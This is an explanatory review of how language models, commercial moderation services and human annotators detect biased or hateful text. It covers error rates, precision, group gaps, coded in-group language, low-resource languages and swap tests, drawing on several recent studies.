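# How far language models and human annotators can be trusted to find biased text

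## What a bias-flagging pipeline does and what its numbers mean

Bias flagging means sorting text into passages that stereotype, demean or disadvantage a social group and passages that do not. Human readers can do this, and so can classifiers, which are programs that learn the distinction from thousands of labelled examples. Researchers, AI companies and platforms increasingly use a large language model instead. They give it written instructions and a text, and it returns a label. A language model used this way is a *flagging model*. People still review the texts it flags, and they supply the *reference labels*, the human judgements that count as correct when someone tests the model. The people who supply these labels are the *annotator pool*.

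This division of labour is already common on social media. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that machine-learning classifiers are the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training data.

### From a written definition to a published rate

Take an invented comment on a workplace forum: "Hire him if you like, but at sixty he won't learn the new system."

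Before any model processes the comment, someone has to define what counts as bias. For *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (2025), Majumdar, Chen and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 46,781 English texts around nine characteristics: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. A text that targets none of the nine counts as unbiased. Age is on the list, so the comment can qualify as biased. If the list covered only race, gender and religion, the comment would count as unbiased, and the later stages could not correct that.

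The definition then goes into a prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older method, in which annotators applied a guideline to many examples and a classifier learned from their labels. Annotators sometimes misread the guideline, but having many labels reduced the effect of their errors. With a prompt, the model applies the policy directly, without such a dataset. This is attractive because a platform can change its policy by editing a sentence. But putting the policy in bullet points instead of paragraphs, or altering its punctuation, can also change the model's answers.

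Next the flagging model labels the comment. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories and returns "safe" or "unsafe"; OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's own policy and returns a decision with an explanation. Other tools return a score between 0 and 1 and let the user choose the threshold. The standard scoring tool in research was Perspective API, a free Google service that has scored text for "toxicity" since 2017 and closes at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that researchers turned its scores into yes-or-no labels at improvised thresholds such as 0.7, which they often did not report. Without the threshold, readers can't tell whether a comment that scored 0.6 was labelled toxic.

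If the model flags the comment, it goes to human reviewers. *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), which used language models to detect gender bias in documents, set up its human check in a typical way. It hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, assigned three to each batch, and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of the test questions right. The annotators' guideline was written to match the model's instructions, which makes the comparison between them fair but means that a flaw in the instructions affects both.

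If two of the three reviewers call the comment biased and one does not, *aggregation* combines their answers into one, usually by majority vote. Some datasets keep more of the original answers. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compares three collections of toxic text. When four of five annotators find a text offensive, the Jigsaw collection records 0.8, while HateXplain and SBIC record only the majority label.

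Finally, someone divides the number of texts labeled "biased" by the size of the corpus and publishes the result. The comment about the sixty-year-old is counted as biased, and a reader of the published rate cannot tell that one reviewer in three disagreed, or that a different threshold would have left it unflagged.

### Who uses such pipelines

One use of a bias-flagging pipeline is auditing training data. Developers train language models on text scraped from the web, and an auditor may want to know how much of it disparages, say, disabled people before a model learns from it. Some developers also delete the text that the pipeline flags. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering training text with Perspective API.

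A second use is scoring chatbot answers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, gave OpenAI's models the same request under different user names and had another language model judge whether the two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. In their illustration, the chatbot advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. They reported harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs on random English prompts. The rate varied by task, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 still includes an evaluation of this type.

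In content moderation, the label determines what happens to a post. The New York Times and Vox Media, for example, built Perspective API into their comment systems. Social researchers want a count of the labels, for example when they score tweets by members of Congress to measure political incivility. Such counts can be wrong without any visible sign. Hartmann and colleagues report one check in which Perspective's toxicity scores matched human judgements of incivility poorly at every threshold.

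### What "bias" can mean

The comment about the sixty-year-old states a stereotype, a negative generalisation about older people. It contains no slur or insult, so a moderator looking for hate speech could reasonably let it stand. To tell whether the comment reflects *different treatment of matched people*, we would need to know what the writer said about a thirty-year-old with the same record.

Researchers use the word "bias" for all of these. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that even papers on the same task often used the word in different senses. Some papers on "racial bias" studied what a text expressed about a group, while others studied how a system treated the people who wrote the text, for instance by scoring tweets in African-American English as more offensive. A flagging model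 can therefore find biased texts and also be biased against certain writers, and testing for one reveals little about the other. The survey also found a gap between the concerns that motivated papers and what the papers measured. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, provide terms for this gap. A *construct* is something we want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or, here, bias. An *operationalisation* is the procedure that produces a number to stand in for it. Income is one operationalisation of socioeconomic status, and a poor one for an artist with a large inheritance and no salary. In a flagging pipeline, the definition, prompt, threshold and voting rule make up the operationalisation, and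 people can easily mistake its output for the construct.

Google's Perspective API learned from labels that did not follow its published definition of toxicity. That definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion", but the instructions to annotators accepted either condition alone, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Many researchers then used Perspective's scores to study hate speech, which is narrower than rudeness because it targets people for a protected characteristic. A model's earlier training can also limit which biases it finds. When Majumdar and colleagues tried Llama Guard, which Meta tuned for moderating AI conversations, it did well on hateful posts but scored close to zero on texts that tie occupations to a gender.

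So the choice of definition determines much of the result before anyone runs the model. It is also a value judgment about which harms matter and to whom. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state the reasoning behind that judgment openly. This is more pressing with models that take a written policy, because whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition.

### The error rates, on 10,000 texts

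In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 texts, 500 are biased under the chosen definition, so the *prevalence*, the share of texts that are biased, is 5%. A flagging model processes the whole corpus and makes two kinds of error.

The model's *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of biased texts that it fails to flag. If the miss rate is 30%, the model misses 150 of the 500 biased texts and flags the other 350. *Recall* is one minus the miss rate, here 70%. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of unbiased texts that the model flags. If that rate is 5%, the model flags 475 of the 9,500 unbiased texts.

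| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 475 | 825 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,025 | 9,175 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are truly biased. Here it is 350 out of 825, or 42%. More than half the flags are wrong because unbiased texts outnumber biased ones by nineteen to one. The model wrongly flags only one unbiased text in twenty, but that still produces 475 false flags, more than the 350 correct ones. The raw share of flagged texts is 8.25%, which overstates the true share of biased texts, 5%.

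Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The model labels 9,375 of the 10,000 texts correctly, just under 94%, but a model that never flagged anything would label 95% correctly.

With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Precision thus depends on the corpus as well as on the model. About 70% of the texts in the benchmark that Majumdar and colleagues built are biased. At that prevalence, a model with the miss rate and false alarm rate above would have a precision of 97%. In a corpus where only 1% of texts are biased, its precision would be 12%. A model's precision on such a benchmark will therefore be much higher than its precision on ordinary web text. The drop could be even larger than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that the two error rates stay the same from one corpus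 to another. They may not, since the biased texts in one corpus can be much subtler than those in another.

### Why repeatable labels can still be wrong

The table's counts depend on knowing which 500 texts are biased. In practice, that knowledge comes from reference labels, which are themselves measurements and need checking. *Reliability* is how consistently repeated or parallel labelling gives the same answer. *Validity* is how well the labels measure what their users say they measure. Jacobs and Wallach quote a short version: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?"

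Their example is height. If someone measures a person many times with an accurate ruler, the small errors fall in both directions and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles will not remove the error. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply the same distinction to language models that act as judges, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

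If the flagging model runs over the 10,000 texts a second time and returns the same 825 flags, it is perfectly reliable on that test, but 475 of the flags are still wrong. Eloundou and colleagues found that, on some features of chatbot answers, their model grader was consistent with itself but seemed to pick up differences on which human raters did not agree. But if an unchanged text gets different labels in two runs under the same definition, at least one of the runs must be wrong. Google retrained Perspective API without announcing each change, and when other researchers later rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

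Parallel labelling can also show that two graders are measuring different things, which rerunning either grader would not reveal. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's own model grader with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. It reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

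Researchers usually test validity by measuring agreement with human labels, and this evidence is only as good as the labels. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its scores would probably match those of other tools that also count arrests as crimes, but a judge would learn nothing from the match about crimes that didn't lead to arrests. Chehbouni and colleagues make the same objection to human judgements in language research, where vague instructions have often left annotators to guess what the researchers meant.

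### Whether a text has one true label

Whether a text is offensive depends on who is speaking, to whom, and who is reading. Some other labelling tasks have answers that hold in every context. For example, Arhin and colleagues mention a picture of a kayak that was wrongly labelled "dolphin" in a popular image collection.

To show this, they relabelled 100 texts from each of their three collections under several readings. On a strict reading, certain words made a text offensive wherever they appeared. On a relaxed one, annotators asked whether the text would be normal in some circumstances, and whether it would be normal coming from a member of the group it mentions. The majority label changed with the reading, and no reading reproduced the original labels exactly. The five authors did the annotation (three of them for one collection), and they offer the results as propositions for others to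 test. The exercise shows that labels can change with the reading, but it is far too small to show how often they do.

Error rates calculated from labels can change when the labels do. Suppose a second pool of annotators judges the same 10,000 texts and agrees with the reference labels except on 100 of the 475 false flags, which they consider biased. By their labels, 600 texts are biased, and the model flagged 450 of them. With the model's answers unchanged, its precision rises from 42% to 55% and its miss rate falls from 30% to 25%.

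Jacobs and Wallach hold that people can measure a contested construct, such as bias, as long as they say which understanding of it they are using. They regard disagreements over which understanding to use as disagreements about values, which more arithmetic will not resolve. The 500 biased texts in the invented corpus are biased by stipulation, but in a real corpus "500 biased texts" means 500 texts that a particular group of people labelled as biased, following particular instructions and a particular voting rule.

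## Which kinds of bias flagging models miss

The 30% miss rate in the invented corpus is an average. A model could have that rate because it misses 30% of every kind of biased text, or because it catches nearly every insult but misses most stereotypes. In the second case the model has a *blind spot*, a kind of biased text that it systematically misses. Anyone who uses flags to compare groups needs a test that measures the miss rate for each group and each type of text separately.

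### Prompted and fine-tuned models on twelve datasets

Majumdar and colleagues drew the texts for their benchmark from twelve existing datasets, which contain hateful posts, stereotypes, and sentences that link an occupation to a gender. A model had to name every characteristic that a text targeted, or answer that it targeted none. The researchers set aside 47% of the texts for testing and removed test texts that closely resembled training texts.

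They *prompted* general-purpose models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with a written policy, and in some runs added five or ten labelled examples similar to the text in question. They also *fine-tuned* much smaller and older models, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by training them further on labelled examples. The largest prompted model had 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and the largest fine-tuned one had 1.5 billion.

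| Model | How the researchers used it | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Policy only | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Policy and ten examples | 4.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Policy only | 13.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Policy and ten examples | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Policy only | 44.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Policy and ten examples | 35.9% | 18.6% |
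| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 9.7% | 22.1% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuned | 7.5% | 20.3% |

The general-purpose models missed few biased texts, but they flagged more than half of the unbiased ones. With the same error rates on the invented corpus, Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples would find 477 of the 500 biased texts and wrongly flag about 5,290 unbiased ones, a precision of 8%. The fine-tuned DeBERTa would find about 462 and wrongly flag about 1,930, a precision of 19%.

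The false alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary web text, because the benchmark's unbiased texts are unusually hard to classify. Many mention a social group, and some reverse a stereotype. One says that a Hispanic professor is a legal citizen, while the biased version says he came illegally. Some of the labels are also debatable. The benchmark counts a story in which an atheist turns out to have several wives as unbiased, because the stereotype is about Mormons, who also appear in the story. A model that flags this story is counted as wrong, though some readers would also call it biased.

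All the prompted models date from 2024, so these percentages may not match the error rates of current models. Those would need a new test.

Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard detected hateful posts far better than stereotypes about gender and occupations. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100) was 90 on the posts in HateXplain, 67, 36 and 17 on three sets of stereotypes, and 1 or less on every set of sentences about gender and occupations. The policy in the prompt listed stereotypes about "gender professions" as biased, so an omission from the policy does not explain these low scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92 on one of the gender-occupation sets, but only 42 and 50 on the two parts of another.

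### Gaps between target groups

Majumdar and colleagues also compared miss rates across the nine characteristics, subtracting each model's lowest rate from its highest. With the policy alone, this gap was 61 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 43 points for the 70-billion one. Adding ten examples cut the larger model's gap to 27 points, and Qwen's from 37 to 20. Llama Guard's gap grew from 51 to 76 points even though its overall miss rate fell, so the examples evidently helped it far more with some characteristics than with others.

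Fine-tuned models had gaps of 31 to 49 points under ordinary training. Giving more weight to errors on rare characteristics during training cut the gap for the small, older RoBERTa model from 49 to 19 points and raised its false alarm rate from 30% to 33%. The same change raised the false alarm rate of GPT-2-large, another older model, from 30% to 55%.

Scores for nationality and physical appearance were consistently weak across methods. Physical appearance was the rarest target in the data, so models had few examples to learn from. The weak nationality scores may be partly due to how the benchmark defines its categories. It counts bias against Mexicans or Chinese people as nationality bias, but bias against Hispanic, Asian or Arab people as racial bias. A model can therefore detect an insult to Mexicans as biased but get the target wrong by labeling it racial.

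Confusion about which groups a text targets was common. On one set of implicitly hateful posts, Llama 3.1 70B scored 99 for recognising that a post was biased, but named exactly the right set of targets for only 66% of them. An auditor who used it could get the total number of biased texts nearly right and still publish wrong numbers for each group.

About 12% of the biased texts target more than one characteristic, such as "Asian mothers only care about grades". The researchers compared each model's miss rate on texts with two targets to its miss rate on texts with just one of them. For gender and sexual orientation, the gap for Llama 3.1 70B was 74 points with the policy alone and 16 points with ten examples. For gender and race, it was 26 and 9 points. RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model with good overall results, had gaps of 44 and 37 points for these two pairs even after the adjusted training,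 which is worse than Llama with ten examples. Majumdar and colleagues caution that they had few good examples with several targets, so these gaps are imprecise.

### Five commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation as a service and never see the model behind it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. (This audit is separate from the later paper on the closure of Perspective API.) It used four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on *implicit* hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open abuse. A language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

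| Miss rate | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | SBIC (implicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 10% | 42% | 64% |
| OpenAI moderation | 26% | 9% | 53% | 33% |
| Perspective API | 21% | 21% | 55% | 75% |

All five services missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. The 33% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, the 70.3% accuracy and 5.6% false alarm rate in the same table imply a miss rate near 54%, which would fit the pattern better.

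Google's low miss rates came with false alarms on 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments and 77% of those in HateXplain. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Its threshold was partly responsible, because converting the scores to yes-or-no labels lost a good deal of information. Perspective gives a randomly chosen hateful ToxiGen text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time.

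The errors also differed by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of them were hateful. It missed very little antisemitism in that set, but it also flagged nearly all the non-hateful texts, so a moderator could learn almost nothing from its flags. Most services often missed hate against disabled people. They also often missed hate against Asian and Latino people, and Microsoft's service was especially prone to this.

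Two of the researchers then read a sample of 1,086 misses to find out why they had occurred. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate, and 8% to 15% to unusual names for the target group. They judged that another 7% to 12% were not hateful and that the dataset had mislabeled them. They were unsure about a further 12% to 18%, so in total between a fifth and a third of the measured misses are open to dispute.

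### How unequal errors distort a comparison

Suppose half of the invented corpus is about group A and half is about group B. Each half has 5,000 texts, of which 250 are biased. The model misses 10% of the biased texts about A and 50% of those about B, a difference well within the range that Majumdar and colleagues measured. It therefore misses 25 texts about A and 125 about B, so the overall miss rate is still 30%.

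If reviewers then check every flagged text without error, they confirm 225 biased texts about group A, or 4.5% of the texts about A, and 125 about group B, or 2.5%. Group A seems to face nearly twice as much bias as group B, although the true share is 5% for both. The reviewers can't correct this because they never see the 125 biased texts about B that the model missed.

Raw flags can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the false alarm rate is 2% for texts about A and 8% for texts about B, perhaps because the model tends to flag texts that merely name group B. The model then wrongly flags 95 texts about A and 380 about B, for the same total of 475 as before.

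| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly biased | 250 (5.0%) | 250 (5.0%) |
| Flagged by the model | 320 (6.4%) | 505 (10.1%) |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 225 (4.5%) | 125 (2.5%) |

Group B looks like the main target of bias before review, but group A does afterward. The model's overall miss rate and false alarm rate don't reveal either mistake. A researcher can correct the confirmed counts, but only with a separate miss rate for each group.

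### Reliance on surface words

In many of the labelled collections that classifiers learn from, the names of minorities appear mostly in hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues found that annotators had labelled 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing one of the study's neutral identity words as hate speech. A model trained on such data can score well by treating the word as a sign of hate speech. It may then flag "My gay neighbour waters my plants" and pass "People from that estate don't do mornings", which generalises about a group without using any word on the usual lists.

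To measure the effect, the researchers took sentences that mentioned a minority, replaced the identity word with its majority counterpart, and compared the hate scores. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences for women and Black people were fairly small. Words for Latino people mostly received lower scores than "white" in the same sentence, which fits the high miss rates for hate against Latino people.

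The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision by masking words and measuring how the score changed. In harmless ToxiGen texts that OpenAI's service flagged, "gay", "muslim" and "christians" were among the words that raised the score most. In hateful texts that it missed, "lucky" and "health" lowered the score most. A sentence such as "Lucky for us, they are naturally suited to cleaning" could pass because of its cheerful words.

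The same tendency causes false alarms on *counter-speech*, which argues against a prejudice. For example, "Saying that women can't drive is nonsense" repeats the stereotype to reject it. In a sample of 928 false alarms, the researchers classed 6% to 9% of each service's errors as counter-speech. Neutral or descriptive sentences that mentioned a group made up a much larger share, which varied by service.

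Reclaimed slurs cause similar problems. Many people now describe themselves as "queer", which was once only an insult, and the word was among the five that contributed most to Perspective's false alarms on ToxiGen. Reclaimed language made up 10% of the errors from OpenAI's service and none of those from Google's or Perspective's, though the researchers counted other slurs separately. A platform that removes such posts silences some of the people it means to protect, and the same can happen to people who write in minority dialects.

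### Coded in-group terms

Some communities use words and signs that outsiders do not recognise. Antisemitic writers, for example, put three pairs of parentheses around a name to mark the person as Jewish, in a sentence that may otherwise be ordinary. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Mihaljević and Steffen in which Perspective recognised antisemitism at a basic level but struggled with its implicit forms, and often flagged legitimate replies to it.

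de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested whether language models know the vocabulary of two extremist forums. Incels is a misogynist forum, and Stormfront a white supremacist one. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum and accepted 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront as in-group language. The best of seven prompted models, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 of 80 on the Incels words and 64 on the Stormfront words.

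Incels vocabulary is easier to identify because its users build new words from a few standard parts. For example, "looksmaxx", which means to improve one's appearance, shares a part with "healthmaxx". The best score on Incels fell to 71 when words containing any of the seven most common parts were excluded. The reference labels for each forum's full list reflect a single expert's judgement.

A model can recognise a word as in-group language and still define it wrongly. When de Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to define Incels terms, it was right 45% of the time without context and 90% after processing ten posts that used the term. For Stormfront terms, it reached 74% with ten posts. Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms, whose meaning a reader often can't infer from the surrounding text. The model expanded KLASP, a Ku Klux Klan slogan that stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle",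 as the harmless-sounding "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount".

Example posts don't always help models recognize in-group words. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme on these forums, but all ten sample posts were about helicopters. In the recognition task, examples led models to find more in-group words but also to mislabel more ordinary words as in-group. An in-group word also doesn't make a post biased, since someone who writes "looksmaxx" may only be discussing the gym.

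One likely reason for the weakness is that developers remove toxic text from training data. De Kock and colleagues argue that this makes models less likely to produce such language but also worse at recognising it. If they are right, auditors who use flagging models to clean training data may be making later flagging models less capable.

### Missing context

Some text doesn't contain enough information for a model to tell whether it is biased. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, give the example "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." This could be admiration or mockery of someone's body, depending on the photograph beneath it and what other people have been saying.

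They separate this from comments with a hidden target, such as "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which looks like nonsense until the reader connects it with the enslaved people whom traders threw overboard. Readers need historical knowledge to understand that comment, and they need the surrounding conversation to understand the one about the clothes. They need neither for a third group of comments, whose meaning is explicit.

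Wang and colleagues argue that treating all these comments alike causes errors. Extra background facts can make a model miss sarcasm, and a model that reasons about a historical allusion without knowing the facts may invent them. Their system first sorts comments into the three groups. A small classifier handles the plain ones. When the target is hidden, a language model writes an explanation, which the system adds to the comment. When context is missing, a language model infers the probable situation by following rules refined on training examples.

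They report results competitive with the best earlier methods on two English and two Chinese datasets, although one rival method did better on a few measures. The only models they tested with plain prompts were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the experiment does not show how much a current model would gain from the same method.

Models can infer only so much from the text alone. A model can guess that "brave" is sarcastic, but if the photograph showed a firefighter, the guess would turn a compliment into an insult. People who see only the text have the same difficulty, and one reason the coders in the audit of moderation services marked cases as unsure was that they needed more context. Hartmann and colleagues recommend further research on giving models the missing information, including who is writing, to whom, and on what topic. Auditors of web text often can't do this, because comments in the corpus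 have already been separated from their threads.

### Thin coverage of a language or culture

A model may also miss an insult because its training data included too little of the language or culture. The Bengali annotation guide in *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example of hate that translates roughly as "their whole kind is bad". The word for "kind" can also refer to caste or community, and a literal English translation loses much of the force.

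In one study, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled Bengali comments from six social media platforms. People labelled 500 of the comments and found 46 of them hateful. On average, the models missed 79.9% of those 46. Claude flagged 26 comments as hateful, and the other three flagged between 9 and 11 each.

There were only 46 hateful comments, so the percentage is much less precise than its decimal place implies. For a single model that missed 37 of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 67% to 89%. The description of the annotators also gives product names without version numbers, so the result can't be tied to a particular release.

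Besides poor Bengali, the wording of the instructions could explain the models' misses. The instructions told annotators to answer "No" when they were unsure whether a comment was hateful, and Pramanik and colleagues blame this rule for the misses. But the human annotators followed the same rule and still found 46 hateful comments. The models' prompt also told them to prefer neutral labels where appropriate, and it asked them to process a whole file of comments, which may have led to less careful work than one comment at a time. The researchers leave a version with an "Uncertain" option to future work, so the share of misses caused by the instructions is still unknown.

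*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested a slightly different task on a larger Bengali dataset of 5,000 comments, half of them hateful. 17 older models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, chose among six labels, including "offensive", "harmful", "violence" and "not hateful". In the main test, F1 scores below 45 were common, even for some of the larger models.

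Those scores reflect wrong labels as well as missed comments, so they are not miss rates. A model that labelled a violent comment "offensive" lost marks even though it had flagged it as hostile, and scores rose when the researchers reduced the number of labels. The labels also cover more than bias. In one comment in the "violence" category, the commenter calls for a cricket official to be beaten with shoes, which is an attack on one man rather than a social group.

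The test is more useful as a measure of stability. Hasan and colleagues gave the same task in four forms, from a single sentence to detailed instructions with examples, and some models' results changed considerably. Larger models were not always better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was steadier than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers estimate to be about three times as large. Models also wrote explanations that closely resembled the human ones even when they chose the wrong label. The researchers acknowledge that their similarity measures give high scores easily, but a fluent explanation is still poor evidence that a label is correct.

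English training data can also contain few examples of hate against some groups. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that this is why the services missed hate against Asian, Latino and disabled people, but they could not check because the companies do not publish the data.

### Where fine-tuning helps

The obvious remedy is to train a model on labelled examples of the kind of bias it misses, and this worked on the English benchmark. The fine-tuned DeBERTa had less than half the false alarm rate of the general-purpose models and a miss rate about as low. It also needed little compute. Majumdar and colleagues report a median of 13 milliseconds per text for the smallest RoBERTa and 591 for Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples. At those speeds, processing 10,000 texts one after another would take RoBERTa about two minutes and Llama more than an hour and a half.

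Labelled examples can also help prompted models, provided the examples are relevant. Qwen 2.5 72B missed 13.6% of biased texts with no examples and 7.5% with ten similar ones. With ten examples chosen at random, it did worse than with none, missing 18.1%.

The advantage of fine-tuning may not carry over to new material. The training and test texts came from the same twelve datasets, and a model can learn patterns specific to a dataset as well as how to recognize bias. Two fine-tuned models scored a perfect 100 on one set of sentences about gender and occupations, a result that is unlikely to come from a general ability to detect stereotypes.

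Perspective API's makers report that, on their own test data, it ranks a toxic text above a harmless one at least 97% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues also got 97% on Civil Comments, a dataset from the same makers, but between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets they tested.

Training on unlabelled text from the relevant community can also help. De Kock and colleagues took a small multilingual model and trained it further on about nine million posts from each of the two extremist forums. They then fine-tuned it on 2,650 labelled English texts to judge how radical a text was. The further training raised its average F1 across the labels from 56 to 60. The model also improved when the labelled texts came mainly from other movements, such as jihadism, but the gains were smaller in French. On a second task, judging how urgently a text called for intervention, training on Stormfront posts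 alone did not improve the model.

Fine-tuning cannot teach a model what its training labels lack. Pramanik and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers on 58,000 Bengali comments labelled by the four chatbots. BanglaBERT, a model built for Bengali, detected hate best when tested against the chatbots' labels. On the 500 comments that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time, but its average F1 across "hateful" and "not hateful" was 0.48 out of 1. A program that answered "not hateful" to every comment would have had the same F1.

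## How a model's own stereotypes and training change its labels

Most of the misses described so far depend on what a text contains. A model's label can also change when only the apparent writer, or the person the text is about, is different. Developers also train models to avoid giving offence, which can lead a model to underuse the label "hateful", overuse it, or refuse to answer.

### How a swap test works

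Suppose a model flags 9% of the posts by Black writers on a forum and 5% of those by white writers. The model may treat the two groups differently, or the groups may write about different things. A *swap test* rules out the second explanation. The tester copies a text, changes only an identity cue, such as a name or a dialect, and gives both versions to the model. Any consistent difference between the labels must then come from the cue.

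A single pair of texts proves little, because a model can label the same text differently in two runs. Testers therefore use many pairs and subtract the share of "yes" answers for the version without the cue from the share for the version with it. A gap of +0.05 for "toxic" means the cue adds five "toxic" labels per hundred texts.

The test only compares the model's answers with each other, so it needs no reference labels but can't show which answer is right. For example, a model that labels every text toxic has a gap of zero.

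Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that most of the apparent difference in how a model treated groups came from using unmatched sentences. They tested GLM-5.3-Flash on HateCheck, a published set of short test sentences. Across the full set, the model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 421 templates that HateCheck words identically for seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

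All four models tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless texts labelled correctly) above 95%. Even so, Hy4 Preview still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

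Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps fell only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition leaves out immigration status, and Hy4 followed that omission closely. Its excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list.

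A swap test assumes that both versions deserve the same label, which is sometimes debatable. English speakers often say "that woman" just to point someone out, while "that trans person" draws attention to the identity. A reader could see a threat against "that woman" as a threat against one person, but HateCheck counts both versions as hateful. This ambiguity can't explain all the misses, because Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening". All four models came from Chinese companies, and the test sentences are short and artificial, so the gaps may differ for other models and for real posts.

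### Small gaps for names, large gaps for dialect

In the HateCheck test, the swapped word names the target of the hate. A cue can also concern the writer, who may not mention any group. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested such cues on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, and collected more than four million judgements.

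In the first experiment, Törnberg varied the names in 211 short self-introductions, using 200 first names that are distinctively Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white in the United States. One introduction was: "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered yes-or-no questions on 39 traits, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. Because the introductions contain almost no evidence about these traits and the instructions did not offer "can't tell" as an answer, the experiment measures how names affect the models' guesses.

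In the second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages of confrontation or frustration in Standard American English, then rewrote them in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. The rewrites kept the same content but used nine documented features of AAVE, such as "ain't", double negatives and "be" for habitual actions.

| Cue | Label | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
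|---|---|---|---|
| Black names | Aggressive | +0.012 | 18 of 19 |
| Black names | Self-disciplined | −0.060 | 18 of 19 |
| Asian names | Intelligent | +0.043 | 17 of 19 |
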